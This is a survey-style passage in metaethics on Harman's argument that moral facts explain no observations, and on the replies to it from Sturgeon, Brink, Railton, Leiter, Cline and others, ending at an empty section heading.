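Harman distinguishes two versions of nihilism. Extreme nihilism is roughly Mackie's view, and it implies that slavery was not unjust. Moderate nihilism is roughly Ayer's view, and it holds that expecting moral judgements to explain observations is like expecting "Alas!" or "Close the door!" to explain something. Harman finds the extreme version hard to accept, but adds that people once found it hard to accept that the earth is round.

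He then says that the argument for nihilism is too quick. It assumes that we can have evidence for hypotheses of a certain sort only if some of them help to explain what we observe. But facts about the average American never explain anything we observe about a particular American, and we still have plenty of evidence about the average American. We get it by collecting evidence about individual Americans, because facts about the average can be defined in terms of facts about individuals. Philosophers say that facts about the average reduce to facts about individuals.

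Colour is another example. If scientists could explain colour vision entirely in terms of surfaces, light and the nervous system, they would conclude that facts about colour are somehow constructed out of these other facts, not that tomatoes have no colour.

Moral facts might reduce to natural facts in a similar way. A watch's accuracy explains why it keeps agreeing with radio time announcements. Its goodness may not explain anything we observe, but perhaps that goodness largely consists in its accuracy. Harman suggests more generally that something is good if it answers to the relevant interests, and that a person ought to do whatever would answer to them.

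The man in Room 306 is a problem for this proposal because his interests conflict with those of the five dying patients, and the proposal gives no way to weigh them. We could define "ought" so that people ought to do whatever satisfies the most interests, but then the doctor ought to cut him up, and that isn't what people ordinarily mean by "ought". Harman grants that there may be a better reduction that nobody can state precisely. He also rejects the argument, inspired by Moore, that no reduction could succeed. The same reasoning would "prove" to someone ignorant of chemistry that water is not H2O.

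According to Harman, ethics is still problematic because nobody can define moral facts precisely in natural terms, and it always seems more accurate to explain people's moral observations by their moral views than by what is actually right or wrong. Colours and the average American each avoid one of these problems. We can't reduce colours precisely either, but mentioning them makes explanations simpler, as when we say that something looks green because it is yellow and the light is blue. We never need to mention the average American in such explanations, but we can define the average exactly.

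Some naturalists would reject the demand for a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a view on which goodness is a natural property that only moral words such as "good" pick out. The failure to find a definition is no objection to this view, but its defenders have to show that goodness helps explain things, as colour does. So realists who point to the possibility of reduction still have to show that moral facts help explain something.

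### Which premises critics can deny

Harvard reconstructs the argument for nihilism, without the qualifications of Harman's second chapter, roughly as follows:

1. A non-moral fact counts as evidence for a moral one in just two cases: when it entails the moral fact, and when its best explanation includes the moral fact.
2. The best explanation of a non-moral fact never includes a moral one.
3. Non-moral facts never entail moral ones.
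4. So nobody can have evidence for a moral fact.
5. So there are no moral facts.

The last step is the easiest to resist, because a lack of evidence is a reason to suspend judgement, as with the number of stars in the Milky Way. Harman himself concludes only that it remains problematic whether we have any reason to suppose there are moral facts.

Step 4 needs the unstated assumption that evidence for moral facts has to come from non-moral facts. Realists such as Ross, who think that some moral claims are evident on reflection, can accept the first three premises and reject this assumption. They avoid nihilism but give up on testing basic moral principles against experience.

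Reductionists can deny premise 3, at least if "entails" covers more than what follows from logic and the meanings of words. If wrongness is some natural property, facts about that property determine which acts are wrong, much as facts about H2O determine where there is water. Nicholas Sturgeon argued against premise 2, claiming that moral facts often explain things, and Harman later replied to him.

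The most general reply is to deny premise 1. Thomas Nagel complained in 1980 that it begs the question to make explanation the test of reality in ethics. Pust argues that a broad version of the premise defeats itself. This version says that, apart from beliefs about which judgements we make, we are justified in believing only what helps to explain why we make them. The principle doesn't seem to explain any of our judgements, so by its own standard we aren't justified in believing it. The verification principle had a similar problem. But Harman says that the assumption behind nihilism is too strong, and someone could give up the broad principle and still think that physicists have a kind of evidence that moralists lack.

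Premise 1 also seems too narrow as an account of ordinary evidence. A falling barometer is evidence of a coming storm even though the storm does not explain the reading. Low pressure explains both. The onlooker's judgement might similarly be a sign of wrongness, if the children's cruelty both causes the judgement and makes the act wrong. But we trust barometers because we can check them against storms, whereas we can trust the onlooker only if we already accept the principle that cruelty makes acts wrong. Harman allows that someone who accepts the principle can treat the sight of the burning cat as evidence that the children are doing wrong, and denies only that the onlooker's judgement supports the principle.

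Philosophers of science disagree about whether explanation plays a special role in confirming hypotheses. Roche and Sober argued in 2017 that it does not, while Lange (2023), in *A false dichotomy in denying explanatoriness any role in confirmation*, thinks that it does. McGrath (2021), in *Moral Confirmation vs. Moral Explanation*, rejects Harman's assumption that an observation confirms only what explains it. She concludes that even realists who think moral facts cause nothing can accept that experience confirms moral claims.

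In a review of McGrath's *Moral Knowledge*, Phillips (2020) outlines the kind of case McGrath has in mind. To fill in the details, suppose you are 80% sure that it is seriously wrong for doctors to mislead dying patients about their chances. Then you learn that a doctor you admire for her integrity regularly does it. If you think she would be only a quarter as likely to do this if it were seriously wrong as if it weren't, your confidence should fall to 50%. Learning only what she does has rationally changed your moral opinion, whether or not any moral fact explains her conduct.

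Phillips finds this persuasive but points out that the discovery bears on the moral claim only because you also assume that she would not regularly do anything seriously wrong. That assumption is partly moral. You presumably came to trust her because she avoided other acts that you already thought wrong, so you are using some of your moral beliefs to test another. An error theorist could agree that, given your other moral beliefs, you should change this one, and still think that all of them are false.

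## Deriving predictions from moral principles, 1984–1995

In the case of the admired doctor, which illustrates McGrath's view, a discovery about someone's conduct counts against a moral claim because we also hold other moral beliefs. Two naturalist realists, Nicholas Sturgeon in "Moral Explanations" (1984) and David Brink in *Moral Realism and the Foundations of Ethics* (1989), had already rested much of their case on tests of this general kind. They held that moral principles, like scientific laws, have observational consequences once we add auxiliary assumptions, as Duhem's physical hypotheses do.

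### Two derivations

Yasenchuk sets out both of their examples. Sturgeon's uses a simple form of utilitarianism:

1. Principle: an action is wrong if and only if something else the agent could have done would have led to more pleasure, after subtracting the pain.
2. Auxiliary assumption: deliberately killing a human being is always wrong.
3. Prediction: whenever someone deliberately kills a human being, something else the killer could have done would have led to more pleasure, after subtracting the pain.

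The word "wrong" appears in both premises but not in the conclusion. The first premise connects wrongness with pleasure and the second connects killing with wrongness, so together they connect killing with pleasure, and whether that connection holds is a factual question. Suppose a police sniper shoots a gunman who is about to fire into a crowd, and everything else the sniper could have done would have led to more misery. Then the prediction is false, so at least one of the premises is false too. Utilitarians will probably give up the second premise, and absolute pacifists will probably give up the first.

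Nobody can observe what would have happened if the sniper had held fire, so the prediction is harder to check than a direct measurement. But people often make reasonable estimates of this kind, and one clear counterexample is enough to refute a claim about every killing. Viggiano points out that Sturgeon's example puts a standard objection to utilitarianism to a new use. Harman's case of the man in Room 306 works in much the same way.

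Brink's example concerns character:

1. Principle: good people keep their promises even at great cost to themselves.
2. Auxiliary assumption: Zenobia is a good person.
3. Auxiliary assumption: Zenobia has made Zelda a promise that will be very costly to keep.
4. Prediction: Zenobia will keep her promise to Zelda.

Brink leaves the third line implicit. Suppose Zenobia promised to look after Zelda's sick father in a week when she could have been interviewing for a job she badly wants. Anyone can see whether she turns up to care for him.

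Neither derivation depends on defining a moral word in non-moral terms, so the two examples refute Ayer's view that moral claims can have empirical consequences, and therefore be verifiable, only if such definitions exist. Sturgeon's principle doesn't have to be a definition, since a utilitarian can present it as a discovery about which acts are wrong, and Brink's principle is obviously not a definition of "good".

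Geoffrey Sayre-McCord argued in a 1988 essay that it is easy to show that moral theories are testable, but that this achieves little because many theories nobody should accept are testable too. Astrologers, for instance, make predictions that anyone can check. Sayre-McCord thought the interesting question was whether moral theories pass the relevant tests. Most philosophers, following Harman, took the relevant test to be whether a theory contributes to the best explanation of our experience.

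### The smiling Absolute

Jobe (1990), in *Sturgeon's Defence of Moral Realism*, argued that Sturgeon's method is too generous, because it works equally well for nonsense. Jobe's parody goes like this:

1. If someone is happy on a Sunday, the Absolute is smiling on them that day.
2. If the Absolute smiles on someone, they will be happy the day after.
3. So anyone who is happy on a Sunday will be happy on the Monday.

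If Jones is happy on Sunday and miserable on Monday, the two premises can't both be true. But Jobe thinks this gives us no more reason to accept either premise, and doesn't show that sentences about a smiling Absolute are true or false. If so, Sturgeon's derivation doesn't answer a non-cognitivist, who says the same about sentences containing "wrong". Ayer's weak criterion of verification had counted sentences about a lazy Absolute as verifiable for a similar reason.

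Yasenchuk is a critic of Sturgeon and Brink but defends them here. An ordinary deduction is valid only if its premises can be true. If the sentences about the Absolute are nonsense, Jobe's deduction is invalid and does not show that the method works for nonsense. If they are meaningful, Jones's miserable Monday shows that one of them is false. As with the apple on the table, no test can show that a claim can be true or false, so Yasenchuk thinks it unfair to expect this of Sturgeon's test. Some philosophers of science, the semantic instrumentalists, have held that scientific theories are only devices for making predictions and are neither true nor false. No experiment could refute this view, but that is no reason to call physics untestable.

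These replies save the method but limit what it can do. Sturgeon's derivation assumes that moral sentences can be true or false, so it can't be used to persuade someone who denies this.

Jobe's example also raises a worry that remains even if its sentences are meaningful. Suppose everyone who is happy on a Sunday turns out to be happy on the Monday. Hardly anyone would take this as support for the hypothesis about the smiling Absolute, because we can tell when the Absolute is smiling only by looking at who is happy, and moods often last for a couple of days anyway. Yasenchuk complains that Jobe never says what a genuine test needs besides a valid deduction. The two faults in the parody suggest that the auxiliary assumptions need independent support and that the hypothesis must help to explain the result.

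### Independent support for the moral premise

Physicists can usually meet the independence requirement on auxiliary assumptions. For example, the law that a body falling from rest covers ½gt² metres in t seconds predicts that a stone will fall 19.6 metres in two seconds, if g is 9.8 metres per second squared and nothing slows the stone down. We can check the ruler and the clock against other rulers and clocks, and measure g in a separate experiment, without first deciding whether the law is true. Yasenchuk quotes the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who says that scientists always test hypotheses in bundles, but "they can be tested in different bundles".

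Yasenchuk explains why we need a reason to believe an auxiliary assumption that doesn't presuppose that the theory being tested is true or false. Suppose a theory and an auxiliary assumption together imply a false prediction, and we want to blame the theory. If our only reason for believing the assumption presupposes the theory, then giving up the theory leaves us with no reason to believe the assumption, and so no reason to blame the theory rather than the assumption. If our only reason presupposes that the theory is false, then we had already rejected the theory and the test adds nothing.

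A hedonist who wants to test Sturgeon's principle needs a reason to believe that deliberate killing is always wrong. She believes that an action is wrong only because it leads to less pleasure, or more pain, than something else the agent could have done. She can't argue that killing is wrong because it destroys the victim's plans and projects, since she thinks that destroying them is wrong only when it reduces pleasure. Her only possible reason is that killing always leads to less pleasure than some alternative. But that is the prediction she wants to test, and it supports her assumption about killing only if she also relies on the principle she wants to test.

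People who are not hedonists could also support the assumption about killing with the Kantian principle that it is wrong to treat people merely as means. Yasenchuk first rejects the objection that this would contradict Sturgeon's principle. Sturgeon's principle specifies which actions are wrong, but leaves open whether those actions share some other feature that also makes them wrong, just as every animal with a heart might also have a kidney. But in this case the two features clearly do not always occur together, since using people is often the most effective way to increase total pleasure, as it would be for the surgeon in Room 306. Someone who accepts the Kantian principle therefore already has a good reason to reject Sturgeon's, without finding out how much pleasure or pain any particular killing causes.

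Yasenchuk contrasts this with a test in chemistry. Suppose the hypothesis is that a liquid is water if and only if it expands when it freezes. (Bismuth also expands when it freezes, but the example still illustrates the point.) To test it, a chemist needs a reason to think that the liquid in a flask is water. Many such reasons are available that don't depend on the hypothesis, such as the liquid's ability to support aquatic life. Yasenchuk can't think of any theory of a natural kind, such as water or gold, that would let us recognize it by only one observable property.

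The chemist also doesn't need to know that being H2O is what makes the liquid water, because its ability to support aquatic life is a sign that it is water. An equivalent in ethics would be an observable sign of wrongness that plays no part in making actions wrong, but no one has found one. If wrong actions gave off a distinctive smell, for example, the hedonist could use it to find out whether killing is always wrong, and then check whether killing always reduces pleasure.

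Brink could suggest another source of support. He thinks that considered moral judgements have some credibility just because of how people arrived at them. The hedonist could then rely on her considered judgement that killing is wrong without saying what makes it wrong. Yasenchuk objects that nobody has explained how considered judgements come to reflect moral facts. A second objection is that we can blame a failed prediction on the principle only if we have better support for the auxiliary assumption than for the principle. If the assumption's only support is that it is a considered judgement, the test will work only on principles that people have not considered properly, and those are hardly worth testing.

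The second objection seems too strong. People can consider two claims equally carefully and still be much surer of one than of the other. Many people who have thought hard about utilitarianism are more confident that the surgeon must not cut up the man in Room 306 than that any general principle is true. The first objection is more serious. Considered judgements have the same problem as the feelings of White's mother, because we can't calibrate them without an independent way of identifying wrong actions, and we don't have one.

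The hedonist's difficulty also affects Brink's own moral theory. Brink thinks that many things, including friendship and the pursuit of one's projects, are good because they are parts of human welfare. His principle is roughly that an action is right if and only if it does more for human welfare than any alternative. Combined with the assumption that it is always right to help elderly people across a busy road when they ask, this principle implies that helping them always does more for human welfare than anything else the helper could have done. But someone who shares Brink's view probably has no reason to think that helping is right apart from its effect on human welfare. So Brink would find it hard to test his principle this way, though someone who also cares about other things might manage it.

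The promise example does better, and Yasenchuk accepts that it meets the independence requirement. We can have good reasons to believe that Zenobia is a good person without knowing whether she keeps her promises. She might be generous, truthful even when it embarrasses her, and patient with difficult relatives, yet unreliable about promises. We can therefore accept that she is good while keeping an open mind about whether good people keep their promises. Yasenchuk also accepts that realists don't need every moral principle to meet the requirement. Physicists accept some claims about the origin of the universe that may have no testable consequences, even with auxiliary assumptions, because they fit with claims that can be tested. Moral principles that nobody can test directly might be supported in the same way, as long as some others pass tests.

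### Why Zenobia kept her promise

If Zenobia keeps her promise, that alone doesn't support Brink's principle, because indefinitely many other hypotheses also imply that she would. Yasenchuk says that scientists choose between such hypotheses by asking which best explains the observation. They treat failed predictions the same way, giving up a well-supported theory only when its falsehood best explains the failure. If Zenobia never turns up, the best explanation may be that she was in a car crash, not that Brink's principle is false.

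Yasenchuk suggests that the best explanation of Zenobia's conduct may be that her family raised her with certain moral or religious beliefs, and that people raised this way usually keep their promises. This explanation mentions her beliefs about right and wrong, but it doesn't imply that any of them are true. If it is the best explanation, her keeping the promise doesn't count as a successful test of the principle.

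Brink could reply that the two explanations are compatible, since a good upbringing might have made Zenobia a good person, and her goodness might have led her to keep the promise. Sturgeon and Harman disagreed about whether moral facts can be part of such an explanation. But some of the difficulty remains even if we set explanation aside and use only probabilities.

Suppose we count Zenobia as a good person because she is generous and honest. If Brink's principle is true, she will keep the promise with probability 0.9, say. If good people are no more reliable than anyone else, the probability is only 0.3. When she keeps it, the likelihood ratio is

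0.9 / 0.3 = 3,

so her conduct supports the principle. This is the kind of support that McGrath thinks moral claims can have whether or not they explain anything. But a psychologist who never uses the word "good" can calculate the same ratio for the claim that generous and honest people keep costly promises. The evidence tells us that certain character traits go together.

Someone who admires only strength and ambition, and regards generosity as a weakness, can agree with the psychologist that generous and honest people keep their promises, while denying that Zenobia is a good person. He too would have given a probability of 0.9 that she would keep her promise, so the likelihood ratio between his view of goodness and ours is 0.9 / 0.9 = 1. Zenobia's conduct gives us a reason to think that good people keep their promises, but only if we are already right that generosity and honesty are part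 of being good.

A naturalist may say that being good consists in having traits like these. In that case, a claim about what good people do is a claim about what people with these traits do, and we can test it like any other claim. But the man who admires strength would reject this account of goodness, and Zenobia's promise gives him no reason to accept it.

Sayre-McCord responded by denying that a moral theory has to explain things to be worth accepting. He thought that a moral principle's role in justifying actions gives us grounds to believe it, just as a hypothesis's role in explaining does. This may be a good defence of moral principles, but it isn't a way to test them by observation. A thief and a judge can both observe everything that happened in a theft and still disagree about whether anything justified it.

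### What every derivation assumes

Both derivations contain a second moral claim. Sturgeon needs the assumption that killing is always wrong, and Brink needs the assumption that Zenobia is good. A general principle of this kind yields no prediction without such a claim. Take the principle that every deliberate killing is wrong. Given any complete list of non-moral facts, we can suppose without contradiction that all the killings on it are wrong, and we don't have to change any of those facts to do so. The principle is therefore compatible with every such list, so combining it with non-moral facts never yields a non-moral fact that they don't already entail. The same holds for Brink's principle, since we can suppose that only people who keep their promises are good. To get a prediction, we have to add something that connects wrongness or goodness with the rest of the world. The principle that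 "ought" implies "can" might be an exception, if it is true by definition, but it only rules out obligations that people are unable to meet.

Viggiano shows how this works in a disagreement between two people who see some children set fire to a cat. One thinks that torturing animals is wrong, and the other sees nothing wrong with it. The first says that what the children are doing will make them less sensitive to human pain. If both accept that it is wrong to do things that have this effect on oneself, they can ask psychologists to test the children. If the children do become less sensitive, the second person has a reason to change their mind. If they don't, the result counts for little, because burning the cat may still be wrong for some other reason. Many critics of realism would not expect an observation to help settle a moral dispute even to this extent. But someone who sees nothing wrong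 with becoming less sensitive to pain will accept the psychologists' findings and not change their view of the children.

Viggiano uses the example to restate Harman's challenge to naturalists. The loss of sensitivity, like the cat's agony, is part of what makes the action wrong, not an effect of its wrongness. If every moral test is like this, observation constrains moral theories much less than it constrains scientific ones, because moral theories don't have to explain what we observe. Viggiano doesn't accept this conclusion in the end, but thinks naturalists can avoid it only by showing that moral facts cause some of the things we observe.

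Because these tests rely on a shared moral premise, they also cannot help settle the dispute between realists and error theorists. An error theorist thinks that both of Sturgeon's premises are false. People do kill each other deliberately, and they often pass up the action that would have led to the most pleasure, but according to the error theorist none of these actions is wrong. The error theorist can therefore accept that Sturgeon's prediction is false, and can also accept that it is true, because false premises often have true consequences. For example, "all whales are fish" and "all fish breathe air" are both false, but together they imply that all whales breathe air, which is true. Error theorists and realists can agree about how much pleasure and pain killings cause, and about how likely Zenobia is to keep her promise. The likelihood ratio between their theories is then 1, whatever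 we observe.

A realist may object that this standard is unfair. Sturgeon says that we should test moral principles together with other claims "of comparable status", and physicists test their theories in the same way. Nobody expects them to test a theory about atoms using only assumptions that don't mention atoms. Someone who doesn't believe in atoms could likewise say that false premises often have true consequences.

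The objection is right that moral premises can be used to test other moral premises. But people who doubted that atoms exist had to explain why quite different experiments, on gases, on tiny particles suspended in water and on radioactivity, gave nearly the same figure for the number of molecules in a given amount of a substance. This would have been an astonishing coincidence if there were no molecules. Neither Sturgeon's derivation nor Brink's has produced a result that would be surprising if nothing were right or wrong. If every killing did turn out to lead to less pleasure than some alternative, the victim's lost future, their family's grief and their neighbours' fear could explain it, and someone with no concept of wrongness could have predicted it for the same reasons.

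## Whether moral facts explain observations, 1984–2026

Sturgeon answered Harman partly with tests of moral principles. In "Moral Explanations" (1984) he also denied Harman's claim that we never need moral facts to explain non-moral ones. He thought historians and ordinary people routinely explain things by citing moral facts, and that many of these explanations are good.

### Hitler, Woodworth and the abolitionists

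One of Sturgeon's examples is that Hitler ordered the extermination of the Jews because he was morally depraved. Another concerns Selim Woodworth, a midshipman who was supposed to lead a rescue of the Donner Party, settlers trapped by snow in the Sierra Nevada. Woodworth looked after his own comfort instead of organizing a proper search, and Sturgeon cites the explanation that he was "no damn good".

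Pomona College's *Reply to Harman* (2022) gives a third example. Slavery is ancient, but vigorous and fairly widespread moral opposition to it first arose in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, mainly in Britain, France and the French- and English-speaking parts of North America. Sturgeon explains this by arguing that slavery in North America was much worse than earlier forms in Latin America.

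Harman would say that Hitler's beliefs and desires explain what he did, and that calling him depraved adds nothing. Sturgeon answers that having those beliefs and desires made Hitler depraved. Similarly, Woodworth was vain, indecisive and indifferent to the stranded settlers he was supposed to save, and these traits made him no good. According to Pomona College, Sturgeon regards this as a discovery that could turn out to be mistaken, like the discovery that water is H2O, rather than as a definition. But chemists found out what water is by splitting it into two gases and measuring them, and it is hard to think of a comparable way to find out that indifference to stranded settlers is bad.

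### The counterfactual test

Sturgeon proposed a test for whether something is irrelevant to explaining an event. If it is irrelevant, the event would have happened without it, and we could have explained the event just as well. Suppose a red car's brakes fail. They would also have failed if the car had been blue, so the colour is irrelevant. If they would have worked with a new brake hose, the old hose is relevant.

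MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* applies the test to Harman's onlooker, who sees children set fire to a cat and immediately thinks that it is wrong. Assuming there are moral facts, would the onlooker have thought the children were acting wrongly if they hadn't been? By supervenience, the children would have had to be doing something different, such as stroking the cat, and then the onlooker wouldn't have condemned them. Likewise, if Hitler had not been depraved, he would not have been the paranoid racist he was, and he would not have given his orders.

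Moral facts don't always pass this counterfactual test. Sturgeon notes that someone who hates children and condemns whatever they enjoy would have condemned them for stroking a cat too. In *Expressivist Explanations* (2012), Neil Sinclair imagines a man called Gilbert who thinks burning cats is wrong because scripture forbids it, when it is wrong because of the pain. If fire didn't hurt cats, burning them wouldn't be wrong, but Gilbert would still condemn it. The test therefore separates people who respond to what makes an act wrong from people who respond to something else.

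To apply the test, though, we need to know what makes an act wrong. We imagine the children stroking the cat because we already think that the cruelty made their act wrong. People who condemn left-handedness can use the same test. They will say that if the boy had not been doing wrong, he would have been writing with his right hand, and his teacher would not have scolded him. By their standards, the wrongness of what he did helps to explain the scolding. Any moral code will pass the test if the people who hold it apply it consistently.

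Sturgeon knows that he relies on moral assumptions, and he argues that physicists are in the same position. Harman might ask us to suppose that the act wasn't wrong, even though the fire, the agony and the laughter were exactly the same. Sturgeon grants that the onlooker would still have condemned it, but points out that we would then be supposing that our moral beliefs are wildly mistaken. If physicists' beliefs were wildly mistaken, and vapour trails had nothing to do with protons, a physicist who saw a trail would still think "There goes a proton." So moral and physical facts both pass the test if we keep our background beliefs, and both fail it if we don't.

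This is a good reply for a single observation, but physicists make many, and mistaken background beliefs tend to conflict with some of them. In 1932 Carl Anderson photographed a trail in a cloud chamber that curved in a magnetic field like the trail of a positively charged particle. The only positive particle then known that could have left it was the proton, but a proton's trail with that curve would have been much shorter. Physicists had to accept a new particle, the positron. Nobody has described an observation that would force people with wildly mistaken moral principles to give them up in this way.

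### If moral truths could not have been otherwise

Many realists think that basic moral truths, such as the truth that it is wrong to torture for fun, are necessary, meaning that they could not have been false. This makes it difficult to ask what we would have believed if they had been false. On the standard theory of counterfactual conditionals, which Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed, every conditional with an impossible supposition is trivially true. It is then true both that we would still have thought torture for fun wrong if it hadn't been and that we would not have thought so, so neither conditional helps answer the question.

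Williamson (2021), in *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism*, defends a theory that makes the difficulty even more striking. It counts two states of affairs as the same if they obtain in exactly the same possible worlds. If torturing for fun is necessarily wrong, then its wrongness is the same state of affairs as 7's being prime, a result Williamson calls "strange, but true". Asking what we would have believed if torture for fun had not been wrong is then like asking what we would have believed if 7 had not been prime.

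Realists can't escape Harman's challenge by appealing to the necessity of moral truths, because we can have evidence about necessary truths. If you are unsure whether 2,021 is prime and a good mathematician tells you that it isn't, you should become more confident that it isn't, even though 2,021 is 43 × 47 and couldn't have been prime. The likelihood ratio for a necessary claim makes sense as long as the probabilities represent how confident someone should be. So we can still ask whether the onlooker's reaction should influence a person who hasn't decided whether cruelty is wrong, and Harman can answer that it shouldn't.

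### Injustice and unrest

Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) develops a moral explanation in more detail than Sturgeon did. Railton starts with a roof that collapsed under snow because the rafters ought to have been at least two-by-eights, but the builder used two-by-sixes. This is a good explanation, and it contains an "ought". It works because everyone knows what a roof is for, and heavy snow brings down roofs that aren't strong enough.

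Railton thinks that a moral "ought" can work in a similar way. Roughly, he holds that an arrangement is morally right to the extent that it would be rational to approve of it if we counted the interests of everyone affected equally and had full and vivid information. A person's interests, in this sense, may differ from what they currently want. A society that heavily discounts a group's interests departs from this standard, and Railton argues that it therefore has a potential for unrest.

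The potential for unrest may never be realized, because the group's members may not know what they are missing, or may be too scattered to organize or too frightened of the police. Unrest becomes more likely when new experiences bring their wants closer to their interests, when repression weakens, or when they stop believing that nothing can change.

Railton's explanation doesn't depend on anyone's moral beliefs. Suppose everyone in a society thinks it is just, but its mine owners save money by skimping on ventilation, and the miners die young. Railton would expect alienation, poor morale and a decline in the authorities' effectiveness well before any miner calls the society unjust, and he would expect these effects to help explain why the miners eventually do. If he is right, this partly answers Harman, who assumed that moral facts play no part in explaining how people form their moral views.

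Sociologists could test Railton's hypothesis, although he admits that nobody can know in advance whether we can state the conditions for unrest informatively. A successful test would support his sociology but not necessarily his moral theory. An aristocrat who thinks that the interests of nobles matter more than those of serfs can accept all of the sociology and use it to predict when the serfs will revolt. Railton acknowledges that his argument presupposes a particular moral theory.

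Unrest is also an unreliable sign of injustice as Railton defines it, because it depends on whether the people being neglected can cause trouble. Infants and people who aren't born yet can't strike or riot, so a society runs much less risk by ignoring their interests than by ignoring the miners'.

### Moral facts that do nothing

Harman replied to Sturgeon in 1986 that moral facts could pass the counterfactual test without causing anything. The natural features of an act might both make it wrong and cause an onlooker to condemn it. The onlooker's judgement would then depend on the wrongness in Sturgeon's sense, because the same features always account for both.

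Something can pass Sturgeon's counterfactual test without explaining the observation, as a barometer shows. Before a storm, the air pressure drops and the barometer falls. If the barometer had not fallen, the pressure would probably not have dropped, and there would have been no storm. The barometer's fall therefore passes the test as an explanation of the storm, although it doesn't cause the storm. We can confirm this by holding the needle still and seeing that the storm comes anyway. We can't run a similar experiment on wrongness because, given supervenience, an act's wrongness can't change unless its non-moral properties also change.

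Cline (2015), in *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin*, reports that Judith Jarvis Thomson made a similar claim about rudeness in 1996. On Thomson's view, people are offended by the features that make a remark rude, and the rudeness itself has no effect. Sturgeon replies that arguments of this kind would rule out far too many explanations. Physical facts underlie thirst too, but we still accept that thirst makes people drink. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks that underlying facts always deprive other facts of any effect. But it doesn't settle whether wrongness is more like thirst or more like a barometer's needle, which moves with the weather but doesn't cause it.

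### The search for a better explanation

In *Moral Facts and Best Explanations* (2001), Brian Leiter argues that Harman and Sturgeon's exchange had led philosophers to discuss the wrong question, whether moral facts are relevant to explanations. Realists need moral facts to be part of the *best* explanations. Following the philosopher Paul Thagard, Leiter counts an explanation as better the more kinds of facts it accounts for and the fewer special assumptions it makes.

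Leiter thinks that moral explanations do badly by these standards. According to Cline, Leiter objects that calling Hitler depraved merely restates what we wanted to explain. For moral judgement in general, he prefers explanations from psychology and biology. One is Freud's theory that conscience is a child's own aggression turned inward. Another draws on the biologist W. D. Hamilton, who showed in the 1960s that a gene for helping relatives can spread even if helping reduces the helper's own reproduction. Full siblings have a one-half chance of sharing a rare gene, so a gene for helping them spreads when the sibling gains more than twice as many offspring as the helper loses. Hamilton's theory also applies to many other animals, so it does better than moral explanations by Thagard's first criterion. Leiter doubts that moral explanations would win by default even if all the rival theories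 failed, because no serious empirical researchers use them.

Leiter's argument is strongest on why human beings make moral judgements at all. But neither Hamilton's theory nor Freud's, which Leiter admits is controversial, explains why the movement against slavery grew when and where it did. A critic of Sturgeon needs a different explanation for that. The obvious one is that more people learned how much the slaves were suffering, which seems to explain the movement's growth without the further claim that the suffering was bad.

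Critics often explain observations by people's moral beliefs instead of by moral facts. Leiter says that people's perception of honesty produces trust. Neil Sinclair answers that beliefs can't always replace the facts. If Brian thrived because his parents treated him decently, he would have thrived even if neither he nor they had ever thought of the treatment as decent. Sinclair is right, and Railton's miners are another example. But a critic can also replace "decently" with a description of what the parents did, such as feeding Brian well, listening to him and never hitting him.

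Cline has a more general objection to moral explanations, which applies even if they are true. The most convincing ones use words like "kind", "honest" and "oppressive", as in "Kindness encourages friendship" or "Racial oppression caused political instability in apartheid South Africa". Philosophers call the concepts behind such words thick, because they seem to both describe and evaluate. Cline relies on Pekka Väyrynen's argument that the evaluation is not part of what these words mean.

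Väyrynen's argument uses a test from linguistics. "Anna regrets drinking instant coffee" suggests that she drank it and that she feels bad about it. "Anna *doesn't* regret drinking instant coffee" still suggests that she drank it, but not that she feels bad. Linguists infer that speakers take the drinking for granted and don't assert it. Väyrynen thinks the same is true of the badness of lewdness, since someone who says that a show is *not* lewd still suggests that it would be worse if it were.

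If Väyrynen is right, "oppression causes instability" is a factual claim that someone with no objection to oppression can accept. Cline concludes that realists like Sturgeon must either identify moral properties with ones we can describe in non-moral terms, which they had hoped to avoid, or rely on the least convincing explanations, those that cite goodness or wrongness as such, like "Mother Teresa's goodness won her a Nobel Prize". Cline admits that Väyrynen's view is controversial and doesn't defend it in full.

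### Program explanations

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit describe how a property can explain something without causing it. When heated water cracks a sealed glass flask, one particular molecule may have struck the glass hard enough to start the crack, but another would have done so if it had missed. The water's temperature ensured that some molecule would strike hard enough. Jackson and Pettit call an explanation that cites the temperature a program explanation, and one that cites the molecule a process explanation.

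Realists can say the same about injustice. Neil Sinclair, for example, cites the claim that the Russian revolution of 1917 happened because of the injustices the working classes suffered. Bread shortages helped to start the protests in Petrograd that February. Perhaps if there had been enough bread, a strike or a shooting would have started them instead, because the injustice ensured that something would. If so, a historian who mentions only the bread leaves out an important part of the explanation.

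Alexander Miller rejected this defence of moral realism. He argued that moral properties seem to belong in our best explanations only because our knowledge is limited. Someone who knew every physical process that did or could occur would already know that the revolution would have happened even without the bread shortage, and could leave injustice out of the explanation.

Mark Nelson replied in 2006 that Miller's argument fails and that Miller had inadvertently found a promising defence of realism. According to Cline, Nelson is one of several philosophers who think that reasoning like Miller's would also eliminate psychological states and DNA. An all-knowing observer could do without temperature too, but that doesn't make us doubt that temperature is real, so to this extent Nelson's defence seems successful. Majors (2007), in *Moral explanation*, goes further and advises even non-naturalists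 to stay open to the possibility that moral properties cause things.

To show that injustice belongs in the *best* explanation, though, a realist has to compare it with other general properties, not just with particular molecules or bread queues. Hunger, fear and the neglect of workers' interests are also general and would also have ensured that something started a revolution, whereas temperature has no such competitor in the flask example.

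Program explanations don't favour realism over non-cognitivism either. Neil Sinclair argues that expressivists, who hold a modern form of Ayer's view, can give program explanations that cite injustice and take them as seriously as any others. An expressivist could say, for example, that someone who blames the revolution on injustice is expressing disapproval of certain conditions and claiming that they made a revolution likely. People's habit of giving moral explanations therefore can't settle the dispute.

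Williamson (2022) makes a related point about generality in *Unexceptional Moral Knowledge*. Critics who say that physical facts caused the onlooker's belief usually have quite specific facts in mind, but the onlooker would have had the same belief if the cat had been a different colour or the children had used lighter fluid. Wrongness is about as general as the belief that an act is wrong, so it may correlate with that belief more strongly than any other candidate. On some views of causation, this makes it the best candidate for the cause.

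However, the rules the onlooker learned as a child are a better candidate for explaining her verdicts than the wrongness of the acts. Suppose she sees 100 acts, of which 40 are really wrong. Her rules forbid 45 of the 100, including 36 of the wrong ones, and she condemns exactly those 45. Her verdicts match the moral facts in 87 cases, made up of the 36 wrong acts she condemns and the 51 acts she correctly doesn't condemn, but they match her rules in all 100. Being against her rules is just as general a property as being wrong, and it also predicts her mistakes. A realist can ask in turn why she learned rules that are mostly correct, but needs something like Railton's account to answer.

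### Evidence that explains nothing

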